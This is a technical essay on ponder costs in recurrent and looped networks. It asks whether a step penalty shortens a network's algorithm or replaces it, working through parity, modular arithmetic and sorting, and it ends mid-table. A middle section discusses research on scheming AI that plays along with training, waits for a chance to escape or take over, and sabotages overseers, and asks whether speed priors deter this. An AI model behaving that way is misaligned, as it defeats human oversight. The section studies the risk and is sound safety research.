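# Comparing the circuits of small networks trained with and without a ponder cost

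## Ponder costs, and why it matters what they change

A ponder cost is a training penalty on the number of steps a neural network takes before it answers. It only makes sense for a network whose number of steps can vary. Most networks pass every input through the same stack of layers, so easy inputs get as much computation as hard ones. A recurrent network instead applies one block of weights, the step function, repeatedly to its own internal state. A looped transformer does the same with one or more layers of a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Neither design fixes the number of repetitions, but a halting unit can control it. This is a small output, computed from the state after each step, that determines whether the network stops and answers. The number of steps a trained network takes on an input is its ponder time.

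Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, observed that a network with no limit on its steps tends to keep going for as long as it can, since it makes no errors until it answers. Ideally, the network would use the fewest steps that solve the problem, but finding that minimum in general would amount to solving the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. Graves instead added a penalty for steps to the training loss (the number that training reduces), so that training balances accuracy against speed.

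A higher ponder cost generally makes a network take fewer steps, but its effect on the computation within those steps is much less clear. It may simply stop the same computation earlier, or it may push training towards a different algorithm that needs fewer steps.

### The two losses

Graves's method, Adaptive Computation Time or ACT, works as follows on a single input. After step n the halting unit gives a number hₙ between 0 and 1. The network keeps a running total of these numbers and stops at step N, the first at which the total reaches 1 − ε. (The constant ε, 0.01 in Graves's experiments, is there so that a network can stop after one step.) Each step then has a weight pₙ. For the steps before the last, the weight is hₙ; the last step takes the remainder R, whatever is left over to bring the sum of the weights to one. The network's answer is the weighted average of its outputs at all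 the steps, ŷ = Σ pₙŷₙ. The loss is

L(total) = L + τ · (N + R)

where L is the task loss, a measure of how wrong the answer is, N + R is the ponder cost, and τ is the penalty strength. On a sequence of inputs the network ponders each one in turn and the ponder costs add up.

Suppose the halting unit gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The total passes 0.99 at the third step, so N is 3, R is 0.6 and the ponder cost is 3.6. With τ at 0.01, that adds 0.036 to the loss. Including R gives gradient descent a signal it can't get from N. Gradient descent adjusts the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss, and small adjustments change R but generally not N, which is a whole number. If the first two halting values rise to 0.3 and 0.6, R falls from 0.6 to 0.1. A little more takes the total over the threshold at step two, and the network stops a step sooner.

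A more obvious choice would be to penalize the expected stopping time. Graves reports that this failed because networks kept the expected stopping time low while still running for many steps. They set the first halting value just under the threshold, kept the following ones at zero, and stopped many steps later. They also made the late outputs so large that these dominated the average despite their tiny weight.

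Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, turned the halting unit's output into an ordinary probability. At step n it gives λₙ, the chance of stopping now if the network has not stopped already. The chance of stopping at exactly step n is then

pₙ = λₙ · (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₙ₋₁)

so that with λ₁ = 0.2 and λ₂ = 0.5, for instance, the network stops at the second step with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The loss is

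L(total) = Σ pₙ · ℓ(y, ŷₙ) + β · KL(p ‖ G)

Here y is the correct answer, ŷₙ is the network's answer at step n, and ℓ is the error of that answer, so the first term is the expected loss over stopping times. G is a geometric distribution, which describes how many coin tosses it takes to get the first heads if each toss lands heads with probability λp. Its mean is 1/λp, so λp = 0.2 corresponds to about five steps. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the network's distribution of stopping times p is from the prior G and is zero only when the two are identical. The penalty strength β sets the weight of this divergence in the loss.

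ACT averages the outputs and then scores the average, so a later output can make up for a bad early one. PonderNet scores each output separately, so every step with a real chance of being the last has to give a usable answer. The penalties also differ. In ACT, τ is a penalty per step and always pushes the number of steps down. PonderNet's KL term pulls the average number of steps towards 1/λp from either side, and it keeps some probability on every stopping time so that training continues to try them. Banino and colleagues doubt that naively minimising the number of steps is a good objective. PonderNet's penalty acts as a ponder cost in the ordinary sense only when the prior favours few steps, so anyone who compares penalties has to keep track of λp as well as β.

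Looped transformers now commonly use the PonderNet form. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) points out that PonderNet's stopping distribution determines both when the network exits and, through the weights pₙ, how strongly training corrects each step. The penalty can therefore affect the computation itself in at least one way.

Both losses are hard to tune. Graves found his networks quite sensitive to τ and saw no obvious way to choose it. According to *LT2* (2026), a paper on linear-time looped transformers, small changes in ACT's penalty can switch a model from halting after one step on every input to never halting before the cap. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) reports that models trained on binary addition with a PonderNet-style loss often collapsed towards one nearly fixed stopping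 time. So only a narrow range of penalties may produce networks worth comparing.

### Three small tasks

Most of the useful evidence comes from three toy problems.

- **Parity** asks whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. In Graves's version the network receives a vector of 64 entries all at once, between 1 and 64 of them set to 1 or −1 and the rest to 0, so it has to invent its own sequence of steps.
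- **Modular arithmetic** combines whole numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number, as a clock does when nine o'clock plus five hours gives two. Popescu and colleagues use expressions with up to ten operations, modulo 23.
- **Sorting** puts numbers in order. Graves's networks received between 2 and 15 random numbers, one at a time, and then had to output their positions in ascending order.

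Such tasks are useful because people already know algorithms for them. A researcher can check a hypothesis about how a network works against a known method, as *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work.

### Reading an algorithm out of a network

A circuit is the set of parts of a network, and the connections between them, that carries out an identified computation. The network's outputs aren't enough to identify a circuit, because different algorithms can produce the same outputs. Suppose a network computes the parity of 16 bits, and we hypothesize that it first computes the parity of the first eight, stores it, and then combines it with the parity of the other eight. The parity of the first eight bits would then be an intermediate result, meaning a quantity the network holds after some step and uses later.

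Researchers usually start with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some quantity from the network's internal state. In the example, the researcher runs the network on many strings, records the state after the step in question, and trains the probe to tell whether the first eight bits held an odd number of ones. If the probe also succeeds on new strings, the state holds that parity in a readable form. The test needs a control, because a probe may pick up something that was already in the input. *Inside the Loop* (2026), which studies looped transformers that follow a chain of links through a permutation, tested the same probes on an untrained network. They scored within 0.008 of chance, so the signal came from the trained weights.

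A network can store a quantity in its state without using it. Activation patching tests whether the network uses it by copying a piece of internal state from one run into another and checking whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. Suppose the first run has three ones in its first half and five in its second, and the second run has two and four. The totals are eight and six, so the answer is "even" in both runs. The researcher then copies only the part of the state that seems to store the first-half parity from the first run into the second. If the hypothesis is right, the second run combines an odd first half with an even second half and answers "odd", which neither run did on its own and which is unlikely to happen by accident.

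*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) applies the same logic to a transformer that multiplies four-digit numbers. It patches in the carry from a source run and counts how often the output digit becomes the digit that the patched carry implies.

Even with such tools, experts disagree about which algorithm a network has learned. For modular addition, researchers have found evidence of circuits that represent numbers as waves and add them by combining the waves. For a related task, multiplication in finite groups, one team proposed a mathematically similar circuit, and another later gave a different interpretation of what the networks had learned. A claim that a ponder cost changed the algorithm therefore depends on correctly identifying the algorithm in networks trained with and without that cost.

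### Stopped early, or computing something else

Suppose two networks are trained to compute the parity of twelve-bit strings. The first, trained without a ponder cost, processes one bit per step and keeps a running parity, so its ponder time is 12. The second, trained with a ponder cost, is just as accurate but stops after 4 steps. It must be doing more in each step, perhaps processing three bits at a time, or using a different method, because the first four steps of the first network's procedure would cover only four of the twelve bits.

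Suppose instead that the first network had finished by step 4 and carried the answer unchanged through the remaining eight steps. Then the second network may be running a shortened algorithm, with the same step function and intermediate results but an earlier stop. Ponder time and accuracy would be the same in both cases. Telling a shortened algorithm from a restructured one, whether the restructuring merges old steps or replaces the method, therefore requires examining the intermediate results.

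Graves speculated that the ponder cost restructured his networks' computation. On parity, he thought higher values of τ led them to compute the parity of larger chunks of the input at each step and then combine the chunks, but he had only step counts and error rates as evidence. No published study seems to have settled the question by reverse-engineering one architecture on one task across a range of penalties, although suitable networks exist. For example, Ibrahimli, Wermter and Lee trained small looped transformers with adaptive halting on decimal sums in *Adaptive Recurrence as Algorithmic Time for Length Generalization in Addition*.

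### The speed-prior argument

Ponder costs also matter to alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. They worry about a model that has some other goal, works out that training would change that goal if it showed, and behaves well for as long as it has to. Good behaviour in training would then be no evidence of good intentions. One hope is to make training less likely to produce such models. Many programs fit the same training data, and a prior is whatever makes training favour some of them over others. A simplicity prior favours programs with short descriptions, while a speed prior favours programs that compute less.

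*Musings on the Speed Prior* sets out the arguments for and against the speed prior. The argument for it is that planning how to deceive is "one step removed" from planning how to do the task. Honest and deceptive models both have to spend time on the task, but a deceptive model also has to work out from its own goal that it should do the task well. A speed prior penalizes that extra computation.

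Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* breaks the extra reasoning down further. A scheming model has to decide to play along with training and check, often and accurately enough, whether the moment to escape or take over has come. It may also sabotage its overseers in the meantime, which requires further reasoning to do successfully and get away with. Carlsmith makes a rough estimate for a network without recurrence that has 1,000 layers and fewer than 10,000 serial steps per input. If deciding to play along takes at least ten of those steps, it uses around 0.1% of the computation that could have gone into earning reward. He estimates that having a simpler goal saves perhaps 0.0001% of the model's parameters, and concludes that the speed disadvantage probably outweighs this benefit.

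Carlsmith calls the calculation initial and hazy, and thinks both effects could easily disappear in the noise of training. He also says it is unclear how the calculation applies to models with more recurrent processing, or to models with a memory that saves them from repeating the decision. The caveat about recurrence is important here because a ponder cost acts on networks that reuse a step function.

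The argument works only if the preference for less computation changes the algorithm itself, not just when it stops. If a penalised model keeps its old step function and only stops sooner, any reasoning in the remaining steps survives. In Carlsmith's example, the scheming comes first because the model decides to optimise for reward before it starts doing so. Stopping early would therefore cut into the useful work and leave the scheming intact. Networks that compute parity do not scheme, but their algorithms are small enough to read, which makes it possible to check whether a ponder cost changes an algorithm at all.

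### The lookup table

*Musings on the Speed Prior* leans towards scepticism but doesn't dismiss the idea. One of its objections is that a deceptive model can store its conclusion about how to behave and then only has to look it up, which reduces the speed penalty on deception. Another concerns models that themselves search for algorithms. The fastest search tends to find the algorithms that are easiest to find, rather than the fastest ones. These are probably simple, and they may be deceptive.

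For small networks, the more pressing objection is that a strong enough speed prior selects a lookup table, since looking up the answer is the quickest way to answer a familiar question. The essay argues that such a table memorises everything in the training data and fails on everything else. To avoid this, the prior also needs a substantial simplicity component. The honest model then has to score better on speed and simplicity combined, so its gain in speed must outweigh its extra description length, and it is very hard to know whether it does. A milder version of the problem is loop inlining, where a program writes out a loop as a fixed sequence just long enough for the training data. For example, a parity program inlined for strings of up to 16 bits fails on 17-bit strings.

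A commenter on the essay replied that this depends on the model of computation. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* distinguishes several ways to measure how much a network computes. One is to convert the network into a Turing machine, an abstract computer that works one step at a time, and count the steps it takes on an average input. Another is to rewrite the network as a circuit of logic gates and count either all the gates (circuit size) or the gates along the longest path from input to output (circuit depth). The commenter granted the objection for Turing machines. In a circuit, however, looking up one entry in an arbitrary table of n entries takes a depth that grows with log n, whereas a function such as "return the last bit" takes constant depth, so in this case a prior on depth favors the real algorithm over the table. The response in defense of the essay was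 that the intended function surely needs more depth than log n, a mild assumption for any realistic task. The commenter also suggested measuring speed in a circuit laid out in physical space, where signals take time to travel along long wires, because looking up an entry in a giant table would then be slow.

The assumption fails for parity. A tree of two-input gates can compute the parity of 64 bits in six levels, while a table of a million training examples needs about twenty levels of two-way choices to select the right entry. Penalising depth does not rule out smaller tables inside a larger algorithm, though. *Training trace priors and speed priors* notes that a speed prior still favours circuits that memorise the results of long calculations.

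A ponder cost does not match any of these measures exactly. It counts applications of the step function but not the work done inside each one, so work moved into a step is not penalised. But the step function has a fixed number of weights, which limits the size of any lookup table it can hold. A complete table for adding two numbers modulo 23 has 23 × 23 = 529 entries, which a small network could plausibly memorise, so a heavy penalty on modular addition could lead to memorisation. A table for the parity of 64 bits would need 2⁶⁴ entries, about 18 quintillion, which no network could store. Once a network trained on parity has no idle steps left to drop, a heavier penalty must therefore change its algorithm or reduce its accuracy.

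## What a cheaper algorithm would be for each task

Procedures for computing the parity of 16 bits differ widely in how many steps they need. A serial scan reads one bit per step and keeps a running parity, which takes 16 steps. A chunked scan does the same with four bits per step, so it takes 4. A pairwise tree first computes the parity of bits 1 and 2, of bits 3 and 4, and so on, all at the same time. Each further step combines neighbouring results in pairs, so eight parities become four, then two, then one, for a total of 4 steps. A network can also compute parity in about one step by counting all the ones at once and passing the count through a periodic function that repeats every two, which gives one value for even counts and another for odd ones.

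| Procedure | Steps | Held after step 1 | Held after step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial scan | 16 | bit 1 | parity of bits 1–2 |
| Chunked scan | 4 | parity of bits 1–4 | parity of bits 1–8 |
| Pairwise tree | 4 | eight parities of 2 bits | four parities of 4 bits |
| Counting | about 1 | number of ones, then the answer | (finished) |

### Shortened, merged or replaced

We can list the intermediate results r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on that a network trained without a ponder cost holds after each step, and the corresponding results s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on for a network that has learned to stop sooner because it was trained with a ponder cost.

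The penalised network runs a shortened algorithm if its results match the other network's from the start (s₁ = r₁, s₂ = r₂ and so on) until it stops, and its last result already contains the answer. It has merged steps if all its results appear in the other network's list in the same order, but with gaps. For example, the chunked scan merges steps of the serial scan, with sₜ = r₄ₜ, because the serial scan also holds the parity of the first 4t bits, but at step 4t instead of step t. In every other case the penalised network runs a replaced algorithm, which has at least one result that the other network never holds, or has the old results in a different order. The tree replaces the serial scan because the serial scan never holds the parity of bits 5 to 8 on its own. Counting also replaces it, because a running parity doesn't record how many ones there were.

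"Equal" here means that the quantities are the same, even if the numbers that encode them differ. Two training runs almost never end with identical weights, and one network may store "odd" as a positive number while another stores it as a negative one. For the same reason, two step functions count as the same if they turn the same intermediate result into the same next result.

The chunked scan and the tree both stop after step 4 and give the same answer for every string, so ponder time and accuracy can't distinguish them. Their intermediate results differ, though. After step 2, the chunked scan holds a single parity of eight bits, while the tree holds four parities of four bits. Both compute the parity of bits 1 to 8 at some point, so finding it proves little. Only the tree holds the parity of bits 9 to 16, and only the chunked scan holds the parity of bits 1 to 12. The comparison has to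 use the state between steps, because a chunked scan may briefly compute the parity of bits 5 to 8, one of the tree's four parities, during its second step.

Parity leaves little room for a shortened algorithm. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) call it in a sense the most sensitive Boolean function, since flipping any one bit flips the answer. A serial scan that stops after 12 of 16 random bits therefore does no better than chance. It can stop early without losing accuracy only if the remaining steps would not change the answer, for instance when a 10-bit string is padded with zeros to length 16.

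Some of these procedures are easier to tell apart on longer strings. At 64 bits, the serial scan needs 64 steps, the scan in chunks of four needs 16, the tree needs 6, and counting still needs about one. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) use this growth in the number of steps to identify what a looped transformer is doing. They record the step at which each output settles, and interpret a flat curve as a shortcut, logarithmic growth as a tree-like scan and linear growth as serial computation. Their models computed running products of permutations, with a fixed number of steps instead of a ponder cost.

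The models appeared to merge steps. Those that learned to rearrange four objects handled one input per step when they had as many steps as inputs, and about four per step when they had a quarter as many. They used neither the tree nor the constant-depth method that theory allows for this task. But on another task, tight budgets caused models to depart from the linear pattern. A ponder cost might not have the same effect as a fixed budget, because it rewards speed but doesn't require it.

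### Why counting takes "about" one step

The exact number of steps depends on what the step function contains. Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that no one-layer transformer of fixed size computes parity at every length. For any function such a layer can compute, the average number of input bits whose flip would change the answer grows no faster than roughly √n, where n is the input length, while for parity it is n.

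*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) gives an explicit construction of a two-layer transformer that computes parity, which is whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones. Attention, the part of a transformer layer that moves information between positions, takes weighted averages. The first attention layer averages the bits to get k/n, where k is the number of ones and n is the length of the string. The network then marks position k, and the second attention layer compares odd positions with even ones to determine whether k is odd or even. A looped transformer with both layers in its step function could do all this in a single step.

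*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) shows how a single layer can compute parity. Attention adds up the ones, and the feed-forward part, a small network that processes each position separately, takes the remainder after division by two. The feed-forward part needs more units as strings get longer, unless some of its units compute a periodic function such as a sine. This construction doesn't contradict the impossibility proof, which concerns one network of fixed size for all lengths. A single layer can be enough for 16 bits alone.

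### Steps and total work

The serial scan, the chunked scan and the tree do almost the same amount of work. Combining 16 bits two at a time takes 15 operations, whether the network does them in a row or in a tree. A ponder cost depends only on the number of steps, not the work in each, so it is higher for the serial scan, which takes 16 steps, than for the tree, which takes 4.

A procedure can even lower its ponder cost by doing more work. Suppose the network has to give the parity of the first bit, the first two bits, the first three and so on. A serial scan computes these one after another. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) describes a parallel alternative, the associative scan, layer by layer. In each layer, positions combine their own results with those of earlier positions, so that after layer l each position holds the combined result of the last 2ˡ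 inputs, or of all the inputs so far if there are fewer. For 16 inputs, the four layers perform 15, 14, 12 and 8 combinations. The total of 49 is more than three times what the serial scan performs, but the associative scan takes only 4 steps, a quarter as many as the serial scan.

In a given network, each application of the step function performs the same arithmetic whether or not the result is useful, so the extra operations add no computing time. Taking fewer steps therefore saves time. The network does this by using parts of the step function that a serial algorithm would leave unused.

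*Parallel Algorithms Align with Neural Execution* (Engelmayer, Georgiev and Veličković, 2023) measures this idleness in graph neural networks, which keep a separate state for each node of a graph and update all the nodes at once. The measure is the number of operations a serial algorithm needs divided by the network's width times its depth, assuming each node does one operation per layer. A serial algorithm keeps at most 1/n of the n nodes doing useful work, while an efficient parallel algorithm can keep a constant fraction busy however large n becomes.

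However, a step function can do only a limited amount of extra work. Liu and colleagues consider a network that processes T inputs in √T chunks of √T inputs each. If it treats every possible chunk as a separate case, its width has to grow exponentially with √T. For 16 bits, it has to distinguish 2⁴ = 16 patterns per step, which is easy, but for 256 bits it has to distinguish 2¹⁶ = 65,536. Parity avoids this growth because the network can count the ones in a chunk without recognising the pattern.

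### Modular arithmetic

Parity is addition modulo 2, so the same procedures work for other moduli, but with a larger modulus there is also more than one way to do a single addition. One method is to add one repeatedly. Adding 5 to 20 modulo 23 this way means starting at 20 and adding one five times, going from 22 back to 0. This method can take up to 22 steps. Another method is to place the 23 remainders around a circle, with the number a at angle 2πa/23, and add the angles. A full turn corresponds to 23, so the sum needs no separate reduction. This takes one step, and researchers have found circuits of this kind in trained networks.

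Adding only two numbers is therefore a poor test of a ponder cost. Of these methods, only repeated increment has serial steps to cut, and a network is unlikely to learn it when it can do an angle addition or look up one of 529 answers in a single step. If the network trained without a penalty already uses one step, a ponder cost can't reduce the number of steps.

Adding 16 numbers modulo 23 is more informative. Serial reduction keeps a running total and takes the remainder after each addition, so it needs 16 steps if it starts from zero. A chunked version or a tree needs 4 steps, and adding all 16 angles at once needs about one. A network could also add the ordinary numbers and take the remainder at the end, but its readout would then have to work for totals up to 352. After two steps, the chunked version holds the total of the first eight numbers and the tree holds four separate subtotals,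 while the angle sum never holds a subtotal.

In a nested expression such as (x × 3 + 5) × 2 + 1, modulo 23, the order of operations matters, so no single sum of the numbers gives the answer. A serial network would work outwards from the innermost bracket. A network can still save steps by combining the operations before it applies them to x, because "multiply by 3 and add 5" followed by "multiply by 2 and add 1" is the same as "multiply by 6 and add 11". Serial evaluation never computes that combined operation, so finding it would be good evidence that the network had replaced the serial algorithm. Popescu and colleagues use expressions with up to ten operations, where a penalty could save many more steps than in a sum of two numbers.

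### Sorting

Sorting shows the difference between the number of steps and the total work most clearly. The table lists both for a network that sorts 16 items and has all of them from the start.

| Method | Rounds | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort, one comparison at a time | 120 | 120 |
| Odd-even transposition | 16 | 120 |
| Bitonic network | 10 | 80 |
| Counting each item's rank | 1 | 120 |

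Bubble sort passes along the list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are out of order. Odd-even transposition compares all the pairs that start at an odd position at once, swapping where needed, then does the same for the pairs that start at an even position, alternating for 16 rounds. A bitonic network merges sorted runs of increasing length, and the successive merges take 1, 2, 3 and 4 rounds. To count ranks, a network compares every item with every other and places each item according to how many are smaller. Attention computes a score for each pair of positions in every layer, so a transformer already has the machinery for this.

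Rank counting incurs the lowest ponder cost, whereas a penalty on comparisons would favour the bitonic network. Ponder time can also help narrow down which algorithm a network uses, because no fixed arrangement of compare-and-swap operations can sort 16 items in fewer than nine rounds. A network that stops after five steps must therefore either fit more than one round into a step or use another method.

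Sorting is also easier to shorten than parity. Odd-even transposition needs at most two rounds if a single pair of neighbours is out of order, so a network that recognises a sorted list could stop early on easy inputs. If it stops too soon on a hard input, the list may still be partly sorted, whereas an unfinished parity scan is useless. A heavier penalty could therefore reduce steps and accuracy gradually while the network keeps using the same method.

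Sorting is harder to classify. Bubble sort can start its second pass before the first has finished, as long as the two don't touch the same items. This reduces 120 rounds to 29 with the same comparisons and outcomes, but the list passes through arrangements that never occur in the one-at-a-time version. It seems best to call this merged steps, because each comparison still receives the same two items, though a researcher who compared only whole lists would call it a replaced algorithm.

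Engelmayer and colleagues tested whether networks learn parallel algorithms more easily. They trained graph neural networks on lists of up to 16 items and tested them on lists of 64, with three seeds per setting. Odd-even transposition sort scored higher than bubble sort in all four architectures they tried. The best score rose from 57.5% to 77.8%, and training took less than a quarter of the time. But the standard deviations were large, and in a repeat with much smaller networks, one architecture did better with bubble sort.

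Their search task gave a much clearer result. Binary search halves the list at each step, so it needs about log n comparisons, while parallel search compares the target with every item at once. Parallel search reached 100% in all four architectures, but binary search ranged from 3.4% to 79.8%. So the method with more comparisons and fewer steps was easier to learn.

Training in these experiments included the correct intermediate states of the chosen algorithm. The results therefore suggest that a parallel algorithm suits a network when training guides the network towards it. A ponder cost gives no such guidance, so a network trained with one would have to find the parallel algorithm by itself.

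### How short can a shortcut be?

A general theory of how far a network can compress serial computation exists for finite automata, which are machines with a fixed set of states that read an input one symbol at a time. The next state depends only on the current state and the symbol, so qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ), where σₜ is the symbol, qₜ is the state after it and δ is the transition rule. A running parity is an automaton with two states, and a running total modulo 23 is one with 23. Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a network that reproduces all T states for an input of T symbols and whose depth grows more slowly than T. They focus on shortcuts of moderate width to exclude giant lookup tables.

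Their first theorem is that every finite automaton has a shortcut with depth proportional to log T. The shortcut combines transitions instead of following states. Each symbol defines a function from states to states. For parity, a 1 means "switch" and a 0 means "stay". Composing functions is associative, so the grouping doesn't affect the result, and a tree can compose all T functions in about log₂ T rounds. The shortcut for nested expressions works the same way.

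Liu and colleagues let each layer have its own weights, which a network with a single step function cannot do. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) remove that freedom in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, and *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also highlights this advance. Their transformer applies a block of eight layers log₂ n times, rounded up, followed by nine final layers. For any given automaton, a single set of weights works at every input length. For 16 bits, this takes 4 loops but 41 layers, compared with 16 layers for a scan that uses one layer per bit. A ponder cost that counts loops would still be a quarter as large for the tree as for the scan.

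Some automata allow shortcuts whose depth doesn't grow with the length of the input. Liu and colleagues obtain these from a theorem by Krohn and Rhodes, which breaks an automaton down into modular counters and simple memory units, much as a whole number breaks down into primes. This works for automata called solvable, which include parity and addition to any modulus. The constant depth may still be large, since the general bound is proportional to |Q|² log |Q|, where |Q| is the number of states, and that product exceeds 1,600 for 23 states. Modular counters, however, need only one layer.

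Composing permutations of five objects is the standard example of a task without a constant-depth shortcut, because such permutations can simulate logic gates. The construction applies a permutation a, then a permutation b, then undoes a, then undoes b. If either permutation is "do nothing", the four moves cancel out. With five objects, a and b can be chosen so that the moves otherwise leave another permutation of the same kind. The sequence then acts as an AND gate, and its output can feed another gate built in the same way. With four or fewer objects, repeated nesting always ends in "do nothing".

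Barrington used this idea in the 1980s to show that a long product of permutations of five objects can evaluate any logical formula of logarithmic depth. A constant-depth shortcut for the product would therefore evaluate all such formulas in constant depth, which would make the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ equal. Most researchers think the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. If they differ, no ponder cost can produce a network of moderate width that composes such permutations in a constant number of steps at every length.

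Li and colleagues describe a hybrid algorithm in which the network first finds the parity of the combined permutation (whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps) in a constant number of layers. This rules out half of the possible answers, and the network then uses an associative scan for the rest. A penalty could therefore replace one part of an algorithm and leave another intact.

Merrill and Sabharwal also measured how much depth and width help in practice. They trained ordinary transformers, without loops, to compose even permutations of five objects and recorded the longest sequence that the best run at each size handled with at least 95% accuracy. Doubling that length took about 4.8 more layers, while doubling the width added only about seven positions to it. A wider step function is therefore a poor substitute for more steps on this task, although on parity a step function that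 can count replaces them very well.

Ordinary training can also find shortcuts. Liu and colleagues trained shallow transformers on 19 automata with sequences of 100 symbols, and the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on every automaton. But the parity networks became less accurate when the share of ones differed from the one half seen in training. Liu and colleagues think these networks count the ones and then fail on counts that were rare in training. A running parity has only two values at any length, and the recurrent networks they tested for comparison kept perfect accuracy. If a ponder cost led a network to count ones instead of scanning serially, its accuracy could therefore stay the same on familiar strings but fall on strings with unusually many or few ones.

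## How a halting penalty reaches the weights that do the computing

Training may not find an algorithm that solves a task in fewer steps, even if one exists. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. A ponder cost can therefore change an algorithm only if it changes the gradients of the weights inside the step function. It can do this through the halting unit, which takes the network's state as input, so the gradient of the ponder cost passes back through it to the weights that produced the state. It can also do this through the stopping weights pₙ, which determine how strongly training corrects each step's output.

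### The gradient in ACT

For every step n before the last step N, Graves derives

∂L(total)/∂hₙ = ∂L/∂ŷ · (ŷₙ − ŷ_N) + ∂L/∂s · (sₙ − s_N) − τ

Training moves the halting value hₙ against this gradient, so hₙ rises when the right-hand side is negative.

The first term measures how hₙ affects the task loss through the averaged answer. The weights pₙ must add up to one, so adding 0.01 to hₙ moves 0.01 of the weight from the last step to step n. This moves the averaged answer in the direction ŷₙ − ŷ_N, and ∂L/∂ŷ converts that movement into a change in task loss. If the answer gets worse, the term is positive and pushes hₙ down. The second term does the same for the state s that the network carries over to its next input, which is also an average over the steps. This term is zero for parity because there is only one input vector.

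The last term is the penalty. For any step n before the last, adding 0.01 to hₙ lowers the remainder R by 0.01 and so lowers the penalty by 0.01τ. The last step's halting value has no gradient, because that step receives whatever weight is left.

The equation has no term for a change in N because Graves treats N as a constant. Banino and colleagues object that this biases the gradient. *LT2* also reports that ACT can make the average number of loops shift suddenly during training.

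The halting unit computes hₙ = σ(w · sₙ + b), where w and b are its own weights and σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1. The penalty contributes −τ to the loss gradient with respect to hₙ and, by the chain rule, −τ · hₙ(1 − hₙ) · w to the gradient with respect to the state sₙ. Backpropagation then carries this contribution from sₙ to the step function. The factor hₙ(1 − hₙ) is 0.21 when hₙ is 0.3 and shrinks towards zero as hₙ approaches 0 or 1.

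This push moves the state in whatever direction raises the halting unit's output. It carries no information about how to solve the task in fewer steps, and training can also raise that output by increasing b, which does not change the step function. By itself, the push seems more likely to shorten the existing algorithm than to produce a new one.

The stopping weights have a larger effect on the computation. The gradient on the output of step n is pₙ · ∂L/∂ŷ, where pₙ is that step's stopping weight. When early halting values rise, training therefore corrects the early outputs more strongly, and the step function learns to make them more useful. But ACT computes the loss only on the weighted average of the outputs, so every output gets the same correction, scaled by its weight.

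### The gradient in PonderNet

PonderNet corrects each output for its own error. If θ stands for the weights of the step function, the part of their gradient that comes directly from the answers is

Σ pₙ · ∂ℓ(y, ŷₙ)/∂θ

If the stopping probabilities for steps 1, 2 and 3 are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the answer at step 1 counts six times as much as the answer at step 3. Putting more probability on early steps therefore trains the step function to answer early.

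The task loss also affects the halting unit. Its gradient with respect to λₙ is the chance of reaching step n, multiplied by the difference between the loss at step n and the expected loss of carrying on. So λₙ rises when the current answer is better than the later ones are likely to be. This involves no preference for speed, which has to come from the KL term. If there is no cap on the number of steps, that term can be written as

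β · KL(p ‖ G) = β · ln(1/(1 − λp)) · (expected steps − 1) − β · H(p) + constant

where H(p) is the entropy of the stopping distribution, a measure of how spread out it is. PonderNet thus charges a fixed price per expected step and gives a discount for keeping the stopping time uncertain. With β at 0.01, the value Banino and colleagues used for parity, the price is about 0.007 per step when λp is 0.5 and 0.023 when λp is 0.9. Raising β raises the price and the discount together, which is why a large β pulls the network towards the prior and not towards a single step.

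Popescu and colleagues showed that loss weights can change the step function without any halting unit. They trained looped transformers on modular expressions with a fixed weight on the loss at each of six loops. Models trained with equal weights needed 4.5 loops on average to reach 95% accuracy, while models whose weights started at 30% on the first loop and mostly declined from there needed 2.5. Earlier stopping can't explain this difference, because every input ran for the same number of loops. However, the equal-weight models never reached 99% accuracy, so they may have learned the task less well. The accuracy curves also don't show which intermediate results either group used.

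Other training schemes block one or both of the routes into the step function. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, the halting unit receives a detached copy of the state, so no gradient flows back through it and the halting loss trains only the halting unit. The stopping time still determines which step the task loss corrects. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) blocks both routes in a second stage of training, which adjusts only the halting unit. That stage can change when the model stops but not what it computes, so it would make a good control for a study of ponder costs.

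### When stopping earlier pays, and when a new algorithm does

Suppose a trained network has a task loss of 0.60 if it stops after step 1, 0.20 after step 2 and 0.05 after step 3, and that each step adds a penalty of τ. The total loss is then 0.60 + τ, 0.20 + 2τ or 0.05 + 3τ. Stopping at step 2 gives a lower total loss than stopping at step 3 once τ exceeds 0.15, because the penalty saved is then larger than the increase in task loss. Stopping at step 1 gives a lower total loss than stopping at step 2 once τ exceeds 0.40. The step function is the same in all three cases, so stopping earlier only shortens the algorithm.

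Now suppose that a second step function exists that reaches a loss of 0.05 after a single step.

| τ | Old, stop at 1 | Old, stop at 2 | Old, stop at 3 | Best stop for old | New, stop at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.55 | 1 | 0.55 |

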